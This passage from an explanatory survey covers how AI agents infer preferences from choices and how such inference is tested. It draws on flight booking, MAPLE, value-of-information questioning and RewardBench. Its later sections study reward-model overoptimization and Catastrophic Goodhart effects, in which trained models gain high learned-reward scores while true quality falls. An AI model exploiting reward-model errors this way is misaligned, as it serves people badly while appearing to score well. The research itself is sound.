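| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The model with shifting weights, from earlier work by Tomlinson and Benson, learns from the data how the average features of a set change the weight a person puts on each feature, but it doesn't explain why context matters.

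Accounting for context improved the fit in every case, but the best model reduced the penalty by only about 2% to 6%. Two of the four datasets used sets of options designed to bring out context effects, so the gain might be smaller on ordinary lists. No model was best everywhere. The Boltzmann rule therefore seems to be a usable approximation, with errors in a predictable direction.

Context effects also make it less clear what a held-out test should count as correct. A test scored on actual choices favors an agent that predicts London with coffee whenever the inferior London trip is on the list. But if the traveler would get more out of Paris, an agent that books Paris whether or not the inferior trip is listed would serve them better.

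### Options the person never considered

An agent can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. In the peanut example from Freedman and colleagues, the shopper never noticed the cheaper pack, so her choice of the flashy one isn't evidence of whether she would pay more for the packaging. Similarly, if a customer sorts a long list of flights by departure time and reads only the first page, an agent that assumes they read the whole list could infer that they rejected a cheap evening flight.

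Freedman and colleagues classify these mistakes by whether the best option was available to the person or existed only in the set the agent assumed. They also classify them by whether the assumed set was smaller than the real one, larger, or partly different.

The researchers measured the harm in a simulation. A robot watched a person's route across a grid that contained lava and a goal, inferred the person's reward, and then planned its own route. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake and compared each robot with one that saw the same route but knew the right set of options. They defined regret as the difference in true reward, which can be negative when a mistake happens to help.

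| Class | Was the best option available to the person? | Set the agent assumed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Smaller than the real set | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Larger than the real set | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Partly different | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Larger than the real set | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Partly different | 2.059 |

When the best option was available to the person, the agent's mistakes about which options she had did little harm on average. She takes the best option, and would also have taken it from the set the agent assumes she had. The agent may believe she rejected options she never saw, but she would have rejected them anyway.

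The peanut shopper is an example of B2 if she would have preferred the cheaper pack. The best option was in the store, but she didn't consider it, and the agent wrongly concludes that she turned it down.

B3 is the most dangerous class because the person's choice can be the worst option in the set the agent assumes. In one example, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed a set in which all the other routes were shorter and had less lava, so it concluded that the person liked long routes and lava, the opposite of the truth. The median regret was zero in every class, but a few extreme cases like this, with regret up to 24.7, made the B3 average high.

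#### When the mistakes cancel out

Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is exactly zero under certain conditions. Suppose there are two possible sets, X and Y. The theorem requires that:

- the person would make the same choice from X as from Y
- it is as likely that the person has X while the agent assumes Y as the other way around
- the agent updates by Bayes' rule and then maximizes expected reward

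The person makes the same choice whichever set is real, so the agent's behavior depends only on which set it assumes. Suppose it earns 5 when it assumes X and 3 when it assumes Y. Compared with an agent that knows the real set, it loses 2 if it assumes Y when the real set is X, and gains 2 if it assumes X when the real set is Y. The two cases are equally likely, so the average difference is zero.

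These conditions will often fail for real people. The peanut shopper would have chosen differently if she had seen both packs. Mistakes also tend to go in one direction, because people often overlook options that a program can list. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why some mistakes are harmless than for predicting that mistakes will be harmless.

The researchers also tested a more realistic bias. To many people the word "goal" suggests the end of a task, so the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed the person had considered other routes too, including one that avoided the lava completely but didn't end at the goal. The person demonstrated a long route that crossed some lava. This small mistake about which routes the person had considered led the robot to infer a very inaccurate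 reward, with a regret of 0.666, a third of the 2 points for reaching the goal.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that an agent should err toward assuming a large set of options, which makes the B3 mistakes less likely, and that it could ask the person which options they had considered. A test on the person's later choices might not expose the problem. If the shopper overlooks the cheap pack again next week, the agent's prediction will be correct, and her behavior alone can't show whether she missed the cheap pack or prefers the other one's packaging.

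### How the choice model changes what the agent learns

An agent can misunderstand what a person is judging even if it knows the options and the person chooses carefully. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in multi-step tasks where people compare two short clips of behavior.

Most earlier work assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, which the researchers call its partial return. But a clip can end before the consequences happen. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and stops just before the crash, while the other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it contains no damage, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

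Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far the behavior falls short of the best possible decisions. If actions have predictable results, the shortfall of a clip is:

regret = value of the starting position − (rewards during the clip + value of the final position)

The value of a position is the total reward that the best behavior would collect from there.

Suppose a van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination, and it starts five steps away, so its starting value is −5. In one clip it drives two steps toward the destination, loses 2 points and ends at a value of −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the other clip it drives two steps away, also loses 2 points and ends at a value of −7, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the older model predicts an even split. The regret model applies the Boltzmann rule to the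 regrets and predicts that people prefer the first clip about 98% of the time.

An agent with the wrong model can learn a reward that leads to the opposite behavior. If we add 2 points to every step, the van gains 1 point per step instead of losing 1. Every two-step clip then scores 4 points higher, so the older model predicts the same preferences as before. But the best plan is now to drive around forever. An agent using the older model could not work out which reward is right from any number of such comparisons. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons from people who follow the regret model, an agent using that model learns a reward that makes the correct behavior best.

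They then tested both models on real people's preferences. They taught participants the rules of a delivery game, describing rewards as amounts of money, and collected 50 people's preferences between clips, 1,812 in total. As in the original flight study, the researchers assigned the reward, so they could check what each model learned.

Neither the older model nor the regret model predicted individual preferences very well. Prediction error was measured with the same kind of penalty as in the study of context effects, averaged over comparisons. Guessing 50% every time gives an error of 0.69. The older model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they gave people's actual preferences a typical probability of about 54% and 57%.

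The small difference in prediction still affected the behavior the agents learned. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, agents that used the regret model reached near-optimal behavior more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal behavior, but the regret model was slightly better in nearly every comparison.

Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons to improve the older model's results. Without that batch, the older model's agents did worse than ones that moved at random. The participants had also passed a test of how well they understood the game. The regret model assumes that people can recognize good decisions, so it might lose some of its advantage with people who know less about the task.

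The two models predict the same preferences when both clips start in the same position, both run to the end of the task, and actions have predictable results. Choosing a flight is like this, because the reward of each flight covers the whole outcome. The difference between the models would matter for an assistant that learns from a customer's reactions to parts of a longer process, such as the first few steps of planning a trip.

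## Does picking the best option more often serve the person better?

Picking the best option more often usually serves the person better, but held-out accuracy counts every mistake equally. An agent that is right more often than another can still serve the person worse if its mistakes are more serious. The test also requires the agent to choose every time, so it gives no credit for recognizing when to ask the person first.

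### The cost of a miss

Regret measures what a choice costs the customer. For one option set:

regret = true reward of the best option − true reward of the option the agent chose

A hit has a regret of zero. Over a whole test:

average regret = share of misses × average regret of a miss

Suppose two agents each choose correctly in 90 of 100 sets of flights. The first gives price slightly the wrong weight and errs only between flights the customer likes almost equally, so each mistake reduces the customer's reward by 0.01. The second doesn't account for the customer's lack of a visa for a certain country, and each of its ten mistakes is a booking with a connection there, which reduces the reward by 5. Over the 100 bookings, the first agent loses 0.1 in total and the second loses 50. An agent that was wrong half the time would lose only 0.5 if each mistake reduced the reward by 0.01.

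In the basic flight task, most mistakes do little harm, because an agent with roughly the right weights errs mainly when the options are almost equally good. Under the angle rule's assumption about pairs, and if the size of a feature difference doesn't depend on its direction, the average regret is 1 − cos θ times the regret from guessing. For the earlier agent with weights of −0.7 on price and −0.8 on stops, θ is 22.2 degrees, so it makes about 25% as many mistakes as guessing but has only 7% of the regret. Accuracy and regret both depend only on θ here, so they always rank two agents in the same order. They can rank agents differently when a rare feature matters a great deal, as the visa does.

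In *MAPLE*, Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025) report a case where picking the best option more often did not serve the person better. MAPLE is a program that learns a person's preferences from a written instruction and from comparisons between pairs of routes. A language model turns the instruction into a first estimate of the weights, and Bayes' rule then updates the estimate after each comparison. In one test, a simulated robot did household tasks for a simulated person who wanted it to avoid things like bumping into furniture or leaving plates on the floor.

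The table shows results after five comparisons. Accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which the inferred weights give the person's preferred route the higher score. Extra cost is how much worse the robot's behavior scores under the true weights when it plans with the inferred weights instead of the true ones.

| Language model that reads the instruction | Accuracy | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (an older method that uses only comparisons) | 82% | 1.40 |
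| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 3.90 |
| Mistral-Large-2 | 85% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 0.67 |

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy is indistinguishable from that of the method without a language model, since both scores have an error margin of 4 points, but its extra cost is almost three times as high. Mahmud and colleagues attribute this to the badly wrong weights it inferred for certain instructions. In their other test, which planned car routes on real maps, accuracy and extra cost mostly agreed. GPT-4o was best on both measures, and the method without a language model was worst on both.

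The robot plans its own behavior instead of choosing from a short list, so wrong weights can do more harm. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can have low error on its data and still lead to behavior with large regret.

### When the likeliest favorite is the wrong choice

As with the Bayesian Assistant, the choice with the highest expected reward isn't always the one most likely to be right. Suppose flight A costs $100 less than flight B but has a stop. Each $100 spent lowers the customer's reward by 1 unit. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the customer doesn't mind stops, and a 40% chance that a stop lowers their reward by 4 units. So A is better by 1 unit with probability 0.6, and B is better by 3 units with probability 0.4.

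- Booking A is right 60% of the time and has an expected regret of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.
- Booking B is right 40% of the time and has an expected regret of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

An agent that tries to be right as often as possible books A, which leaves the customer 0.6 worse off on average than booking B. A would be better only if the chance that the customer doesn't mind stops were above 75%.

The posterior mean leads to B. The mean weight on stops is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−4) = −1.6, so under the mean weights A gains 1 on price and loses 1.6 on the stop. That is the same difference of 0.6, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages:

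average of (weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2) = (average weight 1 × feature 1) + (average weight 2 × feature 2)

The left side is the flight's expected reward, and the right side is its reward under the posterior mean. The agent knows the features of every flight on the list, so it only has to average the weights.

To maximize accuracy instead, the agent would find the best flight for each possible customer, add up the probabilities of the customers who share a favorite, and book the flight with the highest total. This method ignores how much each customer stands to lose.

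The posterior mean can fail when the reward isn't linear. Suppose a customer accepts only flights within two hours of a favorite departure time, which the agent thinks is equally likely to be 6 AM or 10 PM. The mean is 2 PM, but the customer would reject a flight at that time in either case. The agent should instead calculate each flight's reward for both possible favorite times and average the results.

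Unlike accuracy, expected reward requires a common scale for the possible customers. The example with flights A and B measures everything in units of $100. But a researcher can't tell from choices alone how strongly a customer feels overall, and could just as well rescale each possible customer's weights to the same length. The weights of the customer who dislikes stops, −1 on price and −4 on stops, would become about −0.24 and −0.97. B would then be better for that customer by 0.73 instead of 3, and the agent should book A, which would be better on average by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.73 = 0.31, even though both customers would still make the same choices as before. A study that reports regret should therefore explain its scale. Money is a natural unit, but using it assumes that $100 matters equally to every possible customer.

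### Percent correctly predicted

Researchers who build statistical models of people's choices have a different objection to accuracy, which they also call "percent correctly predicted". *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights into the performance of choice models* (Muñoz, Hess and colleagues, 2026) repeats an argument by the economist Kenneth Train, who wrote the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*. Accuracy depends only on which option a model gives the highest probability, so a model that gives an option 99% gets the same score for that choice as one that gives it 51%.

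This is a serious problem for forecasting. Suppose each of 100 customers has a 60% chance of choosing a nonstop flight over a cheaper one with a stop. A model with the correct probabilities predicts about 60 nonstop bookings. Counting only each customer's most likely choice gives a forecast of 100, and an airline that relied on it would cancel the one-stop flight, which about 40 people want. Accuracy can also make a useless model look good. As Muñoz and colleagues point out, if 95% of choices are for the same option, a model that predicts it for everyone is 95% accurate.

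*Scalable Kernel Logistic Regression with Nyström Approximation* (2024) calls accuracy "not a recommended index" for comparing such models, and reports it only to allow comparison with earlier studies. The standard measure in the field is log-likelihood. For each held-out choice, the researcher takes the probability the model gave to the option the person actually picked, then adds up the natural logarithms:

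log-likelihood = ln(probability of choice 1) + ln(probability of choice 2) + …

A probability of 1 adds zero, and lower probabilities add more negative numbers, so a score closer to zero is better. The table compares four invented models on four choices between two flights. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which puts log-likelihood on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Probabilities given to the chosen flights | Accuracy | Log-likelihood | Geometric mean |
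|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 50% | −2.77 | 0.50 |
| Hesitant | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 100% | −2.39 | 0.55 |
| Confident | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.40 | 75% | −1.23 | 0.73 |
| Overconfident | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 75% | −4.64 | 0.31 |

The hesitant model is always right, but its log-likelihood is only a little better than guessing. The overconfident model is as accurate as the confident one, but a single bad prediction makes its log-likelihood worse than guessing.

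Log-likelihood discards some information too, because it depends only on the probability given to the chosen option. With three options, a model that gives 50% to the chosen one gets the same log-likelihood whether it divides the rest as 49% and 1% or as 25% and 25%. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each option's probability and its outcome (1 if chosen, 0 if not). It is 0.49 for the uneven split and 0.375 for the even one, where lower is better.

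One argument for accuracy is that a booking agent must pick one flight, and it books the same flight whether its confidence is 51% or 99%. Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that many uses of machine learning, such as passport gates, need only a yes or a no. *Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models* (2021) uses accuracy for a practical reason, which is that many of the methods it compares don't produce probabilities. Log-likelihood also ignores how bad a mistake is, just as accuracy does. A probability of 0.40 for the flight the customer wanted gets the same penalty whether the wrong booking would leave the customer worse off by 0.01 or by 5.

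Average regret is therefore the more relevant measure for an agent that always books without asking. The probabilities matter again if the agent is allowed to check with the customer, since it has much more reason to ask at 51% than at 99%.

### Knowing when to ask

As future work, Lin and colleagues suggest using the posterior to learn when to ask for help, as the human assistants in FlightPref could.

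Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an agent that makes this decision with a rule from decision theory:

value of a question = expected reward after hearing the answer − expected reward of acting now

The agent asks a question only if the expected gain in reward outweighs the bother to the customer. In the earlier example of flights A and B, suppose B's reward is 0. If the agent acts now, it books B and gets 0. If it first asks whether the customer minds a stop, there is a 60% chance that the customer doesn't, and the agent books A and gets 1. Otherwise it books B and gets 0. Asking therefore raises the expected reward by 0.6.

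The question's value depends on how much the choice matters to the customer as well as on how unsure the agent is. If the differences between the flights were a tenth as large, the question would be worth 0.06. If A were better for both kinds of customer, the question would be worth nothing, because neither answer would change the booking.

Dong and colleagues use a language model to estimate the quantities in this rule. The model assigns a probability to each possible preference, proposes multiple-choice questions, and predicts how likely each answer is. For each answer, it then estimates the preferences again as if the person had given that answer. The agent asks the most valuable question and repeats the process until no question is valuable enough to justify asking.

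#### Results on the flight task

In the flight test, the agent sees five of a customer's past choices, can ask questions, and then picks one of three new flights, each described by eight features. The score is the true reward of the chosen flight minus 0.01 or 0.05 for each question. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.1.

| When the agent asks | Average reward of the flight | Questions per booking | Score if a question costs 0.01 | Score if a question costs 0.05 |
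|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Whenever the model feels it needs to | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Always twice | 0.32 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Always four times | 0.36 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Until it is 90% confident | 0.24 | 2.82 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| By value of information, assuming a cost of 0.01 | 0.36 | 1.49 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| By value of information, assuming a cost of 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

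Using the value of information, the agent asked fewer than half as many questions as when it always asked four, and found equally good flights. Asking until it was 90% confident took almost twice as many questions and led to worse flights. The method also scored higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash, reaching 0.28 and 0.23 at the two costs, compared with 0.24 and 0.21 for the best alternatives.

The models' estimates of what a question is worth are still rough. When the penalty per question was 0.05, the GPT-4.1 agent would have scored higher by assuming it was 0.01, so it was asking too few questions. Gemini asked too many in a guessing game that mixed animals with medical diagnoses. With a penalty of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. With accurate estimates, an agent that follows this rule can't do worse on average than one that never asks. Dong and colleagues report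 that, across all their tests, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they tuned the alternatives for each task and penalty.

One of their examples shows why confidence alone is a poor guide to when to stop. A correct diagnosis was worth 10 points, a correct animal was worth 1, and each question subtracted 0.05. After nine questions about a patient, the model was 90% confident in a wrong diagnosis, and a rule of stopping at 90% would have accepted it. But with a 10% chance of missing 10 points, further questions could raise the expected score by up to 1 point, so the agent kept asking and had the right diagnosis after 13 questions. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions with the correct answer, though it was only 55% confident. The 90% rule would have required nine more questions to reach the same answer.

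### Questions the customer can answer

A question that would be informative in theory is no use if the customer can't answer it. Mahmud and colleagues designed MAPLE to take this into account when it asks a person to compare two routes:

1. MAPLE scores each available pair of routes by how uncertain the person's answer is.
2. It goes through the highest-scoring pairs in order and has a language model judge whether the person could answer, given their comments on earlier questions.
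3. It asks about the first pair that passes, or about the highest-scoring pair if none does.

These tests used simulated people, who could not answer when the two routes were too similar in the features they cared about most. In the route-planning test, they could answer 64% of randomly chosen questions but only 43% of those chosen by score alone. The language model's check raised the 43% to 58%, and MAPLE then predicted unseen preferences more accurately.

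The way MAPLE calculates the score probably explains the drop from 64% to 43%. For each possible set of weights, it takes the probability of the less likely answer, then averages these probabilities. A pair that is nearly a tie under every set of weights scores close to the maximum of 0.5. If half the sets give one route a 99% chance of being preferred and the other half give the other route a 99% chance, the pair scores only 0.01, even though the person's answer would practically rule out half the sets. The score therefore favors questions about near ties, which are hard to answer and where a wrong choice would leave the person only slightly worse off.

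The check also needs a capable language model. To beat a coin flip, the share of answerable questions the model accepts and the share of unanswerable ones it rejects must add up to more than 100%. On the route-planning questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 72% of the answerable ones and rejected 62% of the unanswerable ones. Mistral-7B's shares were 65% and 30%, worse than a coin flip. In the household test, where few of the high-scoring questions were answerable, the check added only two or three answers over 30 questions.

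### Reporting how often the agent decides alone

A held-out test that lets an agent decline to choose can give the agent credit for asking the person when it should. The researcher then reports both the share of option sets the agent decides alone, often called coverage, and its accuracy on those sets.

Suppose two agents both have a held-out accuracy of 70% when forced to choose every time. The first agent is more accurate when it is more confident. Out of 100 sets of options, it is right on 95% of the 40 where it is most confident, 70% of the next 30, and about 37% of the last 30. The second agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right.

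| Share decided alone | Accuracy of the agent that knows when it is unsure | Accuracy of the agent that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95% | 70% |
| 70% | 84% | 70% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |

Suppose a miss carries a penalty of 0.5, and a question carries a penalty of 0.1 and always leads to the right flight. The agent whose confidence predicts its misses should then decide 40 sets alone and ask about the other 60, for a total penalty of 2 × 0.5 + 60 × 0.1 = 7. The other agent has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 on every set it decides alone, so it should always ask, for a total penalty of 10. Either agent would have a total penalty of 15 if it decided every set alone.

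Accuracy on the sets where the agent chooses means little without the coverage, because an agent can score close to 100% by deciding only the easiest few. A fair comparison holds coverage equal or shows accuracy at several levels of coverage, as the table does. The researcher should also set the confidence threshold before the test, since setting it afterward can make an agent look better than it is. An overconfident agent, like the version of Gemma trained on correct answers, will decide alone too often.

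Even a well-calibrated agent shouldn't decide when to ask by confidence alone. If two flights are almost equally good for the customer, the agent may be only 50% sure which is better, but it shouldn't ask, because the wrong choice would reduce the customer's reward by only 0.01. If the agent is 95% sure that a connection won't require a visa, and a mistake would reduce the reward by 5, the expected regret of booking it is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The agent should ask in this case if a question reduces the reward by only 0.1.

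## Does a high score hold when the options change or the agent searches harder?

A held-out score is a good guide only when the options are like those in the test and the lists are about the same length. If two features always occurred together in the test, the agent may have learned the wrong one, and its choices will then fail when an option has one feature without the other. If the agent searches thousands of options for the highest inferred reward, it tends to find ones whose reward it has overestimated. In studies of language models, accuracy usually predicts the results of picking the best of several responses, but it predicts the results of training a model on the inferred reward much less reliably.

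### Features that always occur together

Suppose a customer cares only about avoiding stops, and JetBlue is the only airline that flies nonstop on their usual route. The customer books JetBlue every time, so the agent infers a weight of 1 on JetBlue and 0 on stops. The customer then starts flying a route where JetBlue always has a stop and Delta is nonstop.

| Route | Flight | True reward | Inferred reward |
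|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | JetBlue, nonstop | 0 (best) | 1 (best) |
| Usual | Delta, one stop | −1 | 0 |
| Usual | American, one stop | −1 | 0 |
| New | JetBlue, one stop | −1 | 1 (best) |
| New | Delta, nonstop | 0 (best) | 0 |
| New | American, one stop | −1 | 0 |

The agent scores 100% on unseen sets from the usual route and 0% on sets from the new one. Testing it on a million more sets from the usual route would still give 100%, because a larger test reduces only the sampling error.

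An agent that keeps a full posterior would do somewhat better. The customer's bookings show only that the weights on JetBlue and on nonstop flights add up to more than zero. If the agent's prior treats the two features alike, its posterior mean gives them the same weight, so on the new route it sees a tie between JetBlue and Delta and is right half the time. The agent can also tell from its posterior that it doesn't know which feature matters, so it has a good reason to ask the customer.

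To detect this kind of mistake, the test needs sets of options in which the features no longer occur together. A researcher could hold out a whole route or airline instead of a random sample of flights, or build sets in which JetBlue has a stop. The researcher needs some idea of which features the agent might confuse, which is harder to get when the options are pieces of text with no list of features.

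Language models that judge text make similar mistakes. A reward model scores responses to a prompt, usually after training on pairs of responses that people have compared. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user says their presentation went terribly. The better response is sympathetic and contains a bulleted list. The judge picks that response, but its stated reason is that the list makes it easier to read. A test would count that choice as correct, even though the same judge might prefer a cold response with a bulleted list to a sympathetic one without.

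### Choosing from many options

Even if the options come from the same source as before, a longer list gives the agent more chances to find one that it overrates. To calculate the effect in a simple case, suppose the true reward of each option follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent's score for an option is its true reward plus an error, and the errors follow the same distribution, independent of the true rewards and of each other. The agent takes the option with the highest score.

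1. The variances of the true reward and the error add up, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. Half of that variance comes from the true reward. On average, an option's true reward is therefore half its score.
3. Let m be the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for 3 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. The highest score among n options then averages √2 × m.
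4. The option with that score has an average true reward of half as much, which is about 0.71 × m.
5. The best option available has an average true reward of m. The expected loss is m − 0.71 × m, or about 0.29 × m.

This gives a loss of 0.29 × 0.85 = 0.25 standard deviations of true reward with three options, and 0.29 × 3.24 = 0.95 standard deviations with 1,000.

| Options | Best true reward available | True reward of the agent's choice | Expected loss | Agent's score for its choice |
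|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 3.55 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.95 | 4.58 |

The longer search still benefits the customer, raising the true reward of the agent's choice from 0.60 to 2.29. But the choice falls further short of the best option, and its score still averages twice its true reward, however long the search. An agent that used its raw scores to decide whether an expensive trip was worth taking would be far too optimistic. Halving every score would correct this without changing which option the agent picks.

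The agent loses about 29% of the possible gain however many options there are, and in this case held-out accuracy predicts that share. The correlation between score and true reward is 0.71, the cosine of 45 degrees, so the angle rule gives an accuracy of 75% on pairs. An estimate with 90% accuracy on pairs would have an angle of 18 degrees and lose about 5% of the possible gain, or 0.16 units among 1,000 options.

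#### Pairs and longer lists

As in the flight task, the same agent is right less often on longer lists than on pairs, because it has to score the correct option above all the others. A search through 1,000 options also ends among the few with the most extreme scores. A pairwise test rarely compares such options, because a typical pair contains two ordinary ones.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for reward models that partly closes this gap. In five of its six subject areas, the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones. If a model won each of the three comparisons 90% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would score the correct response highest 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. In practice, all three comparisons involve the same correct response, so the mistakes tend to coincide and the figure would usually be higher.

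Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs. Some of the drop must come from the longer lists of options, since guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. The rest could come from harder material. Most of the new benchmark's prompts are unpublished requests from real users, so reward models are also less likely to have seen them in training.

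### When a few errors are very large

Normally distributed errors are a mild case because very large ones are extremely rare. Suppose instead that an agent scores 999 of every 1,000 options exactly right but adds 20 to the score of the remaining one. The overrated options are otherwise ordinary, with an average true reward of 0.

This agent is 99.9% accurate on pairs, because only about 0.2% of pairs contain an overrated option, and in half of those the overrated option is the better one anyway. In a list of 1,000, however, the chance of at least one overrated option is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, and the agent always picks one if it can. Its expected loss is about 1.9 units, twice that of the agent with normal errors, which was only 75% accurate on pairs. With three options, the 99.9% accurate agent has the lower expected loss, at less than 0.003 units.

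Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this problem in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Kwa and colleagues distinguish errors by their tails, meaning how quickly the probability of a large error shrinks as the error grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this probability shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

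One case they consider is an agent that accepts any option scoring above some threshold. If the errors are independent of the true reward, the result depends on the tails:

- With light enough tails, raising the threshold raises the average true reward of the accepted options without limit, provided the true reward itself has no upper limit.
- With heavy-tailed errors, and true rewards with sufficiently lighter tails, the average true reward of the accepted options eventually falls back to that of a random option. At a very high threshold, nearly every accepted option is there because of its error.

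Kwa and colleagues also consider language models trained to produce responses with high scores. Developers usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, to limit how much training changes the model. The penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed, because a model can respond as before almost all the time and very occasionally give a response with an enormous score. This can raise the average score as high as we like, with a KL divergence as close to zero as we like, while the true reward stays about the same. Training won't necessarily find such a model, and it can't exist if the scores have an upper limit.

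Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models to see which case applies in practice. The larger model had 7 billion parameters, and its scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. Its scores on 30,000 random strings were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for text with unusually high scores, but the best they found scored less than 2 points above the usual response, and the Llama model was extremely unlikely to produce it.

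These reward models therefore seem to have light tails. However, the test measured the scores rather than the errors. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of the true reward. For instance, a reward model that overrates long responses repeatedly errs in the same direction.

### Low error without low regret

An agent that optimizes an inferred reward can reach situations that were rare in its data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues ask when a low error on the data still guarantees low regret. They measure the average size of the error in the reward instead of counting wrong choices. They also consider the worst case, which is the most harmful inferred reward whose error on the data is within the allowed limit.

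Their main result has two parts. If the data give every possible situation and action some probability, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow an inferred reward to meet that level and still lead to behavior with high regret.

A single choice is enough to show why. Suppose flights with a connection that requires a visa make up 1 in 10,000 of the flights in the data, and the average error of the inferred reward is 0.001. All of that error could fall on the visa flights. The agent would then overrate each of them by

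0.001 ÷ 0.0001 = 10

If such a connection reduces the customer's true reward by 5, the agent will tend to book one whenever it appears among otherwise similar flights. Ruling this out would require an average error below 5 × 0.0001 = 0.0005. The required error falls as the dangerous option becomes rarer. When there are very many options, some must be rare, so a guarantee that covers all of them may need an error too small to achieve.

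Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from an initial policy. The penalty helps only to the extent that the initial policy avoids the dangerous behavior and the penalty is strong enough to keep the agent close to that policy.

The theory shows that a harmful reward can pass the test, not that an agent is likely to learn one. An agent with a simple linear reward can't give visa flights a special bonus unless it has a feature for them, whereas a large neural network can much more easily be wrong about one rare kind of option. The result also applies only to a fixed set of data. A developer who has people judge the options an agent actually selects can find errors that the original data would almost never reveal.

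### Reward models for language models

Developers use a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and developers keep the one the reward model scores highest, which is the search through a list described above. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers gradually adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores. This also changes the options, because after enough training the language model writes responses unlike any in the reward model's training data.

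According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the reward model's score usually keeps rising during such training, while the quality as people would judge it rises for a time and then often falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. To study it without paying people to judge every response, Gao and colleagues introduced a method that uses a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. A smaller reward model is trained on pairs of responses labeled by the gold model. The researchers then know the true reward of any response, just as researchers in the flight studies know the customer's weights.

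#### An early test of accuracy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used this kind of set-up to test whether held-out accuracy predicts the quality of the final model. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations.

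For each combination they measured the copy's accuracy on response pairs from RewardBench. They then optimized a language model with the copy, and compared the result with optimizing for the gold model directly:

share of the gain achieved = gain in gold reward using the copy ÷ gain in gold reward using the gold model

Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. These correlations are substantial, although Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. Their stronger point is that reward models with almost the same accuracy often led to quite different results. They also found outliers from the predictions of the normal model of reward plus error, which suggests that the errors were not simply independent noise.

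The choice of test pairs also mattered. For best-of-n sampling, the most predictive pairs compared a middling response with a poor one. The most predictive pairs for PPO compared a good response with a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the model further and the reward model has to distinguish between good responses. Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two improved the prediction slightly, raising one rank correlation from about 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

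Subject matter made a larger difference. Accuracy on math prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n sampling results on math, while accuracy on chat prompts had a correlation of only 0.29. With PPO, even accuracy on math prompts barely predicted the results on math.

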